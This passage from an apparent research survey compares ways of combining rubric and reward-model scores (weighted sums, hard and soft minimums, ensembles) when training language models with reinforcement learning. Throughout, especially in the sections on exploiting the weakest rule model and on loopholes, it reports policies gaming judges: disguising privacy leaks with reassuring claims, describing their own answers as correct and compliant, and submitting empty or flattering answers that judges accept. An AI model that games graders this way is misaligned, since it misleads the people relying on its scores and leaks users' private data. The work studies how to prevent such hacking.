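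| ProRubric with one all-inclusive group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the aggregation caused part of the loss. But strictness itself does not explain the improvement. Partial credit, which scored each group from 0 to 3, did as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. The differences among the better variants are within the variation between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore does not attribute the improvement to hard conjunction. It notes that none of these variants scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

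With the all-inclusive group, which applies full conjunction, every response got the same reward in 63–66% of the sets of eight sampled responses, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. Only about 23 of the 64 prompts in each batch contributed to the update. Appropriateness did not fall, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with two to five rule groups, which is consistent with a weaker training signal.

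Every variant in the table remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Rewards still add up across groups, so writing more can still raise the total. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 under the weighted sum and 3,000 before training. In a rerun that saved the policy every 50 steps, grouping slowed the decline in appropriateness but didn't stop it. The score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps under the weighted sum, while ProRubric was still at 50.3. By step 300, ProRubric had fallen to 35.3.

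### Checking other explanations

Length seems to explain little of the weighted-sum policy's low appropriateness score, which rose only to 27.1 when halving the limit on response length made its answers 42% shorter. Improving the weights did not help either. The score was 25.3 after tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate ones.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model helped, but coverage improved little. With a coefficient of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the weighted sum reached 49.3 on appropriateness and 28.4 on coverage, and that coverage score was less than 2 points above the untrained model's. The weighted sum and ProRubric differed most clearly at a coefficient of 0.01, where the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5. At 0.04, ProRubric led by 4.3 points on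 appropriateness, less than the minimum of 5 that the researchers had predicted.

The training data was not the cause. Supervised fine-tuning on responses selected by rubric score raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than the untrained model and every reinforcement learning variant, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But it lowered accuracy on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left accuracy almost unchanged.

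Doctors did not grade the trained models' answers, so the results depend heavily on the model used as judge. On a separate set of responses labelled by physicians, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.62 for agreement with the physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its agreement was lowest on complex responses. A judge from a different family, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the weighted-sum policy in 66% of decided cases, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The judges disagreed about ProRubric, with GPT-5.6-luna choosing the untrained model in 80% of decided cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 33%.

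The main pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model. Appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the weighted sum, but ended at 45.8 under ProRubric and 47.6 under the single overall score.

Results in other subjects were less clear-cut. On a general measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lost 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better in all four. In science, grouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one alone recovered at most about 3 points, while ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on a benchmark of research questions, where users want a thorough list.

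The researchers also added a criterion to every checklist that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised the appropriateness score under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria had. With ProRubric, the score reached 43.1. The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so part of the gain is unsurprising. Still, a minimum can only protect rules on the list, and no rule on the original checklists discouraged burying the main advice.

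### From yes-or-no criteria to graded rule scores

Most of this evidence concerns yes-or-no criteria. With graded scoring, two responses that both break a rule can still have different minimum scores. Fan and colleagues found that converting a Mistral judge's graded scores to yes or no before averaging reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 31.4%, largely because many responses tied. With a stronger judge, the share fell from 84.9% to 62.8%. A minimum of graded scores should therefore leave fewer groups without a signal than the two thirds measured in the medical experiment, as long as the scores share a scale.

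The medical experiment also differs from a minimum because ProRubric's judge reads a whole group of criteria and returns one verdict. The word-for-word version works the same way. Taking the minimum of separate verdicts compounds their errors. If a rule model wrongly rejects a compliant response 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a response that obeys eight rules passes all eight checks only 66% of the time. The all-or-nothing rewards in *AdvancedIF* and *Rubrics to Tokens* combine separate verdicts, so those experiments are closer tests of a minimum, and they show smaller and less consistent gains.

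Learned scores may also conflict less than accuracy and format did. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a single reward model. Equal weights improved all three, raising the Qwen3 model's overall average from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights added only 0.6. The three scores were highly correlated, so there was little conflict between them. However, the same reward model provided both the training and test scores, so the experiment could not detect damage that this model misses. Rules as different as privacy and tone, scored by separate models, would probably conflict more.

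Developers can also apply the strict treatment to only some of the rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps a weighted sum of graded scores but sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1. In the sodium bicarbonate example, this would give 0 to the answer with the unsafe dose and leave the safe but incomplete one at 0.74. The result depends heavily on which rules count as essential. If only privacy were essential in the running example, C would get 0 and the other three responses would keep their averages. If all three rules were essential, all four responses would get 0, including B, which scores 0.7 on every rule. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how the criteria depend on each other, so that a response earns less for a criterion if it has failed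 that criterion's prerequisite.

Montero and colleagues tested a soft minimum on up to 17 judged criteria and got higher HealthBench scores than with a sum of standardized scores. HealthBench's detailed criteria were also the measure of coverage in the medical experiment, where coverage rose while appropriateness fell.

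## Many models of one quality and one model for each rule

Researchers first used the minimum to combine several reward models that all score the overall quality of a response, and only later to combine rule scores. The formula is the same in both cases but serves a different purpose, so only part of the evidence about those models applies to rules.

### How many models a bad response must fool

Response C from the running example has an added sentence claiming that it contains no personal data. If a developer trains three privacy models and uses the lowest of their scores, C gets a high reward only if the sentence fools all three. If the developer instead uses the lowest score from one model each for privacy, accuracy and tone, the accuracy and tone models correctly give C high scores, because the answer is accurate and polite. Only the privacy score can lower the reward, so C gets a high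 reward if the sentence fools that one model.

Let f_i be the false-positive rate of model i. If n models check the same rule and make their mistakes independently, the probability that all of them accept a violation is

f_1 · f_2 · … · f_n

With one model for each rule, a response that breaks only rule j passes with probability f_j, provided that the other models correctly accept it. Adding more rules does not lower this probability. A response that breaks two rules passes only if both of the corresponding models make an error, but a policy that breaks one rule at a time needs only one error per response.

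*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, reports that a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of the time and wrongly rejected 6.8% of the time on medical rubrics, measured against a panel of frontier models. Three such judges with independent errors would all accept a violation 0.11% of the time, so a single judge would let through 94 times as many. If all 16 responses in a group broke the rule, at least one would get through 82% of the time with one judge and 1.7% of the time with three.

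The redundant judges also compound wrong rejections, so a compliant response passes all three only 81% of the time. A response that obeys three different rules, each with its own judge, passes at the same rate. A minimum over rules therefore wrongly rejects compliant responses just as often, but without the protection against fooled judges that redundancy provides.

### Worst-case optimization over an ensemble

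In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested optimizing the lowest score from an ensemble (a group of reward models). They called this worst-case optimization and reasoned that it is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

Because true quality is hard to measure, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on those labels. The five models differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

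They first sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Compared with a single small reward model, the ensemble raised the gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores also helped, but with noisy labels the average eventually led to worse choices as the number of responses grew, while the minimum did not.

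In PPO training, taking the minimum reduced this decline but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed it without notably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered the score considerably. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little.

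Coste and colleagues also tried averaging the five scores and subtracting a multiple of their variance, which has the same form as the small-k approximation to the soft minimum. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the plain average, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the plain average pushed the policy towards responses that some of the models overrated.

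#### Mistakes that every member makes

The setup probably favoured ensembles, because the labels came from one consistent model and the added errors were random. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. Ensembles from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from the same run.

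Taking the minimum was usually not the best way to combine the reward models' scores. In one summarization test, each method picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with a summary from the starting policy. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 88.3% with the minimum of five from different pretraining runs, and 90.0% with their average. With the smallest reward models, the minimum did slightly better than the average, at 72.7% to 72.1%.

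Some flaws remained in every ensemble. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the data that the reward models learned from, where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. They demonstrated this with averages, but a minimum could not have prevented it, because if all five models overrate lists, the lowest of their scores is also too high.

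Two of these reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different summaries out of the same 16 more than half the time. Frequent disagreement is therefore weak evidence that at least one model in an ensemble will detect a particular flaw.

A simple formula shows how shared mistakes limit an ensemble. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, supposes that a fraction π of cases defeats every model, and that each model otherwise errs independently with probability α. The probability that all m models fail is then

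β(m) = π + (1 − π)·α^m

Suppose each privacy model still accepts 10.3% of violations, but 5% of violations get past every model. Then α is 5.6%, and with three models, 5.02% of violations get past all of them instead of 0.11%. Adding more models cannot bring this rate below 5%.

Real models tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item, though the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. In Chen's study of 67 models, every model missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all of them would miss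 only 2.3%.

Chen also shows that pairwise correlations do not determine β for three or more models, since two sets of models can have the same correlations but different values of β. To measure how often an ensemble fails as a whole, a developer has to count the known violations that every member accepts.

#### Overrating and underrating

The minimum of several noisy scores tends to be too low. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that underestimating is better than overestimating. Their reward model had five scoring heads on one shared network, and they trained one policy on the lowest of the five scores and another on the highest. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. On some tasks, the policy trained on the highest score improved faster at first but later got worse.

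Their explanation is that most prompts have many good answers, so the policy can still find another if the reward model underrates one. But if the reward model overrates a bad answer, training moves the policy towards it.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the scores with random numbers to imitate a reward model that has failed completely. Benchmark scores fell most with a single random reward, less with the lowest of five, and least with a constant reward. They point out that taking the minimum narrows the range of the rewards, which brings training closer to the harmless constant case. The lowest of five standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single number. The narrower range cannot be the whole reason the minimum works, because averaging five numbers narrows the noise further, to 0.45, yet the average did worse than the minimum in their experiments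 with real scores. It would also not help under GRPO, which standardizes the rewards and so scales the noise back up.

They considered the pure minimum too conservative to recommend, and their method mixes it with the score of the most confident head. After 800 steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with a 40% weight on that head than with that head alone, and 2.0 points higher with a 60% weight.

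### Two theorems about shared error

Recent theory explains why ensembles help and where they stop helping. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider n reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. Let R_n be their average score, r̄ the average over all the models that the procedure could produce, and r* the true reward. Let π(r) be the best policy for a reward r under a fixed drift penalty. If all the rewards are bounded, then

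E_π(R_n)[r*] → E_π(r̄)[r*]

and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In words, a policy trained on a large ensemble earns as much true reward as one trained on the procedure's average model. If the procedure has no bias, so that r̄ = r*, this is the best achievable policy. If every model shares a bias, the ensemble converges on the biased policy, as with the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

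The theorem describes a limit and gives little assurance about an ensemble of five. Its underlying bound contains a constant that grows exponentially as the drift penalty weakens. For rewards between −1 and 1 and the penalty coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, that constant is above 10^23 in the worst case.

The theorem also covers only the average. As the ensemble grows, the minimum keeps falling towards the lowest score that any training run would produce, so it does not settle at r̄ even when the models are unbiased. Shared errors pass through it unchanged. If model j's score is q + c + u_j, where q is the true quality, c an error common to all the models and u_j its own error, then

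min_j (q + c + u_j) = q + c + min_j u_j

The minimum acts only on the individual errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ask how much a search for high scores can exploit the error that remains after averaging. The search draws K candidate responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest ensemble score R. Assuming that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response satisfies

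E[R − q] ≤ b + √(2v·ln K)

where b is the judges' average offset for the prompt and v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best candidate in the search, is at most 2√(2v·ln K). The offset drops out of this second bound because it affects every candidate equally.

For J judges with normally distributed errors, equal error variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

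v = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

In one of their tests, four reward models from three families reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent models would. With 32 candidates, the bound on overstatement (leaving out b) is 2.63σ for one model, 2.15σ for these four, and 1.32σ for four independent models.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Agreement between judges is therefore no evidence that they are right, and a developer needs an outside check, such as human labels or known answers.

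One comparison of aggregation formulas found no clear winner. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. The minimum score selected a correct answer for 13 problems, the average for 12, and the best single model for 9.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows how errors shared by evaluators can affect training. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The evaluators were the policy itself and three fixed models from other families. This average is the logarithm of the probabilities' geometric mean, so the reward already penalized a single low score. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write empty, formulaic justifications that most of the evaluators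 scored highly. Using the minimum would have helped only if at least one of the four had kept giving these justifications low scores. In the version with a single evaluator, showing it the correct answer on 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

### What carries over to distinct rules

The main benefit of an ensemble does not carry over. Let q_j be the true degree to which a response obeys rule j and e_j the error in its score, and let a be the rule that the response truly obeys least. The lowest score cannot exceed the score on rule a, so

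min_j r_j ≤ q_a + e_a

The reward therefore overstates the true minimum by at most the error of one rule model, but the other models don't reduce that error. Suppose privacy is the worst rule in all 32 candidates and the privacy model's errors have standard deviation σ. Afrin and Shihab's reasoning then bounds the overstatement at 2.63σ, the same as for a single judge, whether the list has three rules or thirty. Coste and colleagues' finding that four or five models are enough likewise can't be used to decide how many rules to use.

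The exception is when rules overlap. If the accuracy model also gives lower scores to answers that reveal more than the user asked for, C needs a mistakenly high score from two models. Protection against a given violation therefore depends on how many models can detect it.

A variance penalty also no longer works as an error detector, because scores on different rules can differ without any of them being wrong. If the privacy model wrongly gave C 0.9 instead of 0.2, the variance would almost vanish, and so would the penalty.

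Yan and colleagues' argument about overrating applies to each rule model separately, because a privacy model that accepts leaks does more damage than one that rejects some harmless answers. Taking the minimum over rules does not guard against overrating by the privacy model, because it uses that model's score as given. Making the privacy model stricter would make overrating less likely, but it would also reduce the other rules' influence.

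The warning about shared mistakes also applies fully to rule scores. He and colleagues saw their policy add sentences such as "all instructions are followed". When one language model judges every rule, such a sentence may raise several scores at once. A response that breaks two rules would then pass almost as easily as a response that breaks one.

### A small ensemble for each rule

A developer can use both designs together by training n models for each of M rules, combining the scores within each rule, and then taking the minimum across rules. If both steps use the minimum, the reward is the lowest of all M·n scores. Uncertainty about a single reward motivates the adversarial derivation of the soft minimum, and that uncertainty exists only in the first step, which combines scores for the same rule.

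The table compares three versions for eight rules, using the error rates of the weak medical judge and assuming independent errors. In the last version, each rule's score is the median of three scores.

| Design | Judge calls per response | Privacy check accepts a leak | Response that obeys all eight rules passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for each rule | 8 | 10.3% | 57% |
| Lowest of three for each rule | 24 | 0.11% | 18% |
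| Middle of three for each rule | 24 | 3.0% | 90% |

Using three models per rule instead of one raises the number of judge calls for each prompt from 128 to 384 for a group of 16 responses. Taking the lowest of the three scores almost eliminates accepted leaks but rejects more than four out of five fully compliant responses. Taking the middle score accepts fewer leaks and rejects fewer compliant responses than using a single model.

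The case for using the middle score is stronger when the models share mistakes. If 5% of leaks get past every privacy model, using the lowest of three scores lets through 5.0% of leaks, and using the middle score lets through 5.9%. The lowest score then gives little extra protection, but the three models' wrong rejections still add up unless the models share those too.

With graded scores, an inner minimum also unfairly lowers the scores of rules with noisier models. The lowest of three scores with independent normal errors is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for privacy and 0.2 for tone, a true score of 0.7 for response B becomes about 0.66 for privacy and 0.53 for tone. Tone would then be the lowest score more often, only because its models are noisier. Averaging within each rule avoids this offset.

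Ensembles that need less compute tend to have less varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work that puts several scoring heads on one shared network, as Yan and colleagues did, and other work that averages the parameters of several reward models. Heads on a shared network are likely to make the same mistakes, since Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did worse when their members came from a single pretraining run. Averaging parameters leaves one model with one score, so there is no lowest or middle score to take.

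Two recent projects resemble the combined design. RaRE, from *Judging the Judges* (2026), trains a policy on rubric scores from an ensemble of judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three models grade each criterion, but uses them to detect when a policy has exploited the training judge's errors. Each of the three agreed with the majority of the other two 95–97% of the time. Because shared errors could produce the same agreement, the researchers also compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field.

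## How a policy comes to exploit the weakest rule model

A minimum over distinct rules usually uses one model per rule. The harm from a flawed model depends on how much the policy gains by exploiting the flaw and how easily it finds a way to do so. For example, the disguised version of response C reveals a home address but claims to contain no personal data. Suppose this claim raises its privacy score from 0.2 to 0.95.

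### What fooling one rule model pays

The amounts below follow from the aggregation formulas, not from a published study. If a trick raises one rule score by d and leaves the others unchanged, an equally weighted average of M scores rises by d/M, no matter which score the trick raises.

Under the hard minimum, the trick pays only if that rule had the lowest score. If the lowest score is m and the second-lowest is s, the reward rises by

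min(d, s − m)

because once the score passes s, another rule is lowest. If another rule scores lower or ties for lowest, the reward does not change.

Under the soft minimum, the trick multiplies one of the exponentials by exp(−k·d), and the reward rises by

−(1/k) · ln(1 − w_j·(1 − exp(−k·d)))

where w_j is the rule's weight before the trick. The table applies the three formulas to responses from the running example.

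| Fooled model | False rise in score | Gain under the average | Gain under the soft minimum, k = 5 | Gain under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, in C | 0.2 to 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tone, in A | 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy, in D | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0 |

Disguising the leak in C raises the minimum three times as much as it raises the average. In A, the rude response, the gain is at most 0.60 because accuracy and privacy score 0.9. In D, accuracy ties with tone for lowest, so fooling the accuracy model alone gains nothing. Deception therefore raises the minimum most when one score is far below the others, and hardly at all when the scores are close.

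In the group of four responses, disguising the leak raises C's advantage from −1.21 to +1.34 under the minimum and from +0.58 to +1.67 under the average. Averaging therefore reinforces the leak whether or not the policy disguises it, while the minimum discourages an open leak but reinforces a disguised one. The disguise also lowers the advantage of B, the response that is decent on every rule, from +1.21 to +0.27 under the minimum.

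A trick that fools several models at once is not limited by the second-lowest score. If one sentence raised all three of D's scores to 0.95, the minimum would rise by 0.35, slightly more than the average would. This is a realistic danger when one language model judges every rule. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions using a weighted sum of rubric verdicts from one judge. One policy, which had first imitated answers written with the rubric in view, learned to describe its own answers as correct, complete and compliant. One such answer to a physics problem scored a perfect 1.0, while another policy's actual derivation scored 0.648. By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the first policy's responses. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to ignore these claims, the policy's overall score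 fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

### How the pressure moves from rule to rule

Suppose a policy's typical response scores 0.8 for accuracy, 0.4 for privacy and 0.6 for tone. Training with a hard minimum would then go roughly as follows.

1. Privacy is lowest, so only a higher privacy score can raise the reward. The policy can leave out private details or learn a phrase that fools the privacy model. Either way it can gain up to 0.2.
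2. Once privacy scores above 0.6, tone is lowest. Raising it to 0.8 gains another 0.2, again through better behaviour or a trick.
3. Accuracy is now lowest, and the policy has no further reason to improve privacy or tone until accuracy overtakes one of them.

A soft minimum shifts the pressure between scores more gradually. Montero and colleagues point out that a score's extra weight shrinks as it improves relative to the others. In C at k = 5, the weight on privacy falls from 96% to 33% once all three scores are 0.95. It falls by the same amount whether the policy has removed the address or only disguised it.

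Once the policy learns to fool the privacy rule model, its responses can leak more private information. If a reassuring sentence earns a privacy score of 0.9 regardless of what the rest of the response discloses, leaking a second address doesn't lower that score. When accuracy becomes the lowest score, training may even encourage more disclosure, since a fuller answer can look more accurate.

Under a minimum, the policy does not always exploit the most easily fooled rule model first. If the tone model accepts any cheerful opening but the policy is already polite, fooling that model does not raise the reward until the other scores reach the tone score. A hard rule with a reliable model can delay exploitation of the other models for a long time. If the accuracy score were stuck at 0.3, below the other scores, fooling the privacy model would not raise the reward, but neither would obeying the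 privacy rule. Under an average, exploiting a flaw in any of the models raises the reward from the start.

With yes-or-no scores, the expected gain from faking a criterion grows as the policy improves. In a conjunctive group of eight criteria, a response earns the reward only if it passes all eight, so faking one helps only if the response passes the other seven. The same is true of meeting that criterion honestly. If each of the other seven passes independently half the time, the expected gain is under 1% of the full reward, and if each passes 95% of the time, it is 70%. With an average, the gain is always one eighth of the full reward, so the conjunctive reward gives a larger incentive to fake a criterion once the others each pass more than about 74% of the time.

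*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the same reasoning to explain why policies learn to collect easy points when scores are summed. Correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care can add the same amount to the score as reminding them to drink water, which takes no clinical reasoning. The paper presents this as an argument about what the reward favours, not a proof of what training will do. Under a conjunction, meeting the last missing criterion raises the reward the most, but that criterion may be the hardest to meet honestly.

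#### What the training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training logs alone cannot, in general, reveal a policy's switch from compliance to deception. They consider a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Because training never uses the true labels, even a record of every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient would look the same if every accepted response were correct. A monitor that reads only this record would raise the alarm equally often with and without hacks.

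For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct responses. Swapping which accepted responses count as correct leaves the record unchanged but reverses the effect of the adjustment. The result covers every possible assignment of right and wrong, so it doesn't rule out monitors that use outside knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

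### When honest compliance wins

The policy learns honest compliance only if its honest attempts score higher on average than its tricks and it produces honest attempts often enough to learn from them. Suppose the user who received response C had asked for the person's contact details, so removing the address lowers the accuracy score to 0.6. Under the minimum, the honest answer then scores 0.6, while a successful disguise scores 0.95. If the disguise works only half the time and otherwise leaves privacy at 0.2, it averages 0.575, slightly less than the honest answer.

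The frequency of hacks matters because training reinforces only what the policy samples. Moya and colleagues showed this with a simple simulated policy. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The reward increased in all three cases.

Their theory gives the condition for the hacked share of accepted responses to grow. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses, and q for the hacked share. The share grows exactly when

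(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. It can be negative, which helps honest compliance. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. The condition describes one moment in training and can change later.

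They also trained a 500-million-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of test responses and 2.2% were correct. Copying is presumably much easier to learn than applying the rules, so equal numbers of examples did not give honest answers an equal chance. (Revealing the true labels of a quarter of the accepted responses during training raised correctness to 95.2%.)

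Studies of finished AI systems also find more cheating when honest work is harder. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives tool-using agents a standard and a hard version of each step, with the same shortcuts available in both. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. Models that almost never took shortcuts in the standard version took them at a measurable rate in the hard one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and most cheated more as the games got harder.

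These tests did not train the models, so they are indirect evidence about training, but they point to a particular risk for the minimum. A rule often scores lowest because it is hard for the policy to obey, and under the minimum, raising that rule's score increases the reward the most.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. The only reward came from the judge, a language model that compared each answer with the reference. They studied 14 known types of empty or manipulative answer that such judges sometimes accept.

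A type's exposure is the rate at which the policy produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it, both measured before training. Multiplying the exposure by the 256 responses sampled per training step gives the expected number of times per step that the policy is rewarded for that type.

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 types, and three runs without intervention showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each type to the policy's fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated the amounts between runs, so that a type the judge often accepted was sometimes common and sometimes rare.

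The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the type of flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure, but that type had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest frequency in only two. Six further runs each added only two types, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower frequency. In all six, the policy first exploited the type with higher exposure.

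In four more runs, the researchers made the judge reject one type by rule, as a developer patching a flaw might. All four policies still found a type to exploit, and exposure predicted which one in three of the runs. Blocking the type exploited in earlier runs delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge scored 0.979 for accuracy on ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.933, but a policy exploited that model in only one of three runs.

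#### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, even though the judges accepted empty answers equally often on problems it solved five to seven times.

The group-relative advantage explains much of the difference, because a pass gets a larger advantage in a group where passes are rare. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19–23% of responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones (using the standard deviation that divides by n − 1). A trick also gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other responses, which is easy when most honest attempts fail.

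The same comparison explains why some policies later switched tricks. Once the first trick makes up most of the group, the group's acceptance rate approaches that trick's rate. Another trick can then become more common only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still samples it. In all six runs where a second trick became common, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

The evidence comes from one small policy and a set of known flaws whose frequencies the researchers deliberately raised. A larger policy may find other flaws. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, but the gap in advantages remained among problems from a single source.

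#### What this predicts for a minimum

Lyu and colleagues used one judge per run and did not test a minimum, but their reasoning carries over to the minimum of yes-or-no rule scores. With that minimum, a trick aimed at one rule earns a reward only if the other rule models also pass the response. The trick's exposure is therefore its frequency, times the chance that the target model wrongly passes the response, times the chance that all the other models pass it.

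Having to pass the other rule models as well should eliminate many crude tricks. Suppose an empty answer passes the privacy model 60% of the time but the accuracy and tone models only 10% each. If the verdicts are independent, it passes all three 0.6% of the time. A reassuring sentence inside a good answer might fool the privacy model only 40% of the time, but if the answer passes each of the other two 90% of the time, it passes all three 32% of the time. A minimum should therefore favour tricks that leave the rest of a response intact. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and a bias towards long answers as typical exploits, and a policy can add any of these to an otherwise good answer.

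A minimum can also turn easy prompts into hard ones. If a policy passes each of three rules 60% of the time, its acceptance rate is 60% with one rule and about 22% with all three, close to the rate on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems. The advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight rises from 0.76 to 1.78. A trick aimed at the privacy model still helps only if it works more than 60% of the time, because ordinary responses pass that rule 60% of the time. This threshold rises as the policy learns to obey the rule honestly, and a trick that works less often than honest compliance starts to become less common.

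No published experiment has tested these predictions. Montero and colleagues added errors to one rule's scores under a soft minimum, but the errors were random, so the policy could not learn to cause them.

### A minimum over reasoning steps

The closest direct evidence on how well a minimum resists exploitation comes from applying it to solution steps instead of rule scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics using a process reward model, which scores each step separately. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of these rewards instead, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. In practice, they used a smooth version of the minimum with a temperature of 0.1.

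In one incorrect solution, the first three steps planned an approach and the next six carried it out with a mistake. Using the sum made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, which teaches a model to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum made every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, training on the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and its best checkpoint averaged 49.3. But at step 270 the model began to exploit the reward model, and the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone.

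The policy learned to give irrelevant pleasantries or empty responses. The reward model processes a response from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more will follow, so it gave a harmless remark a high score. When that remark was the whole response, no bad step lowered the minimum.

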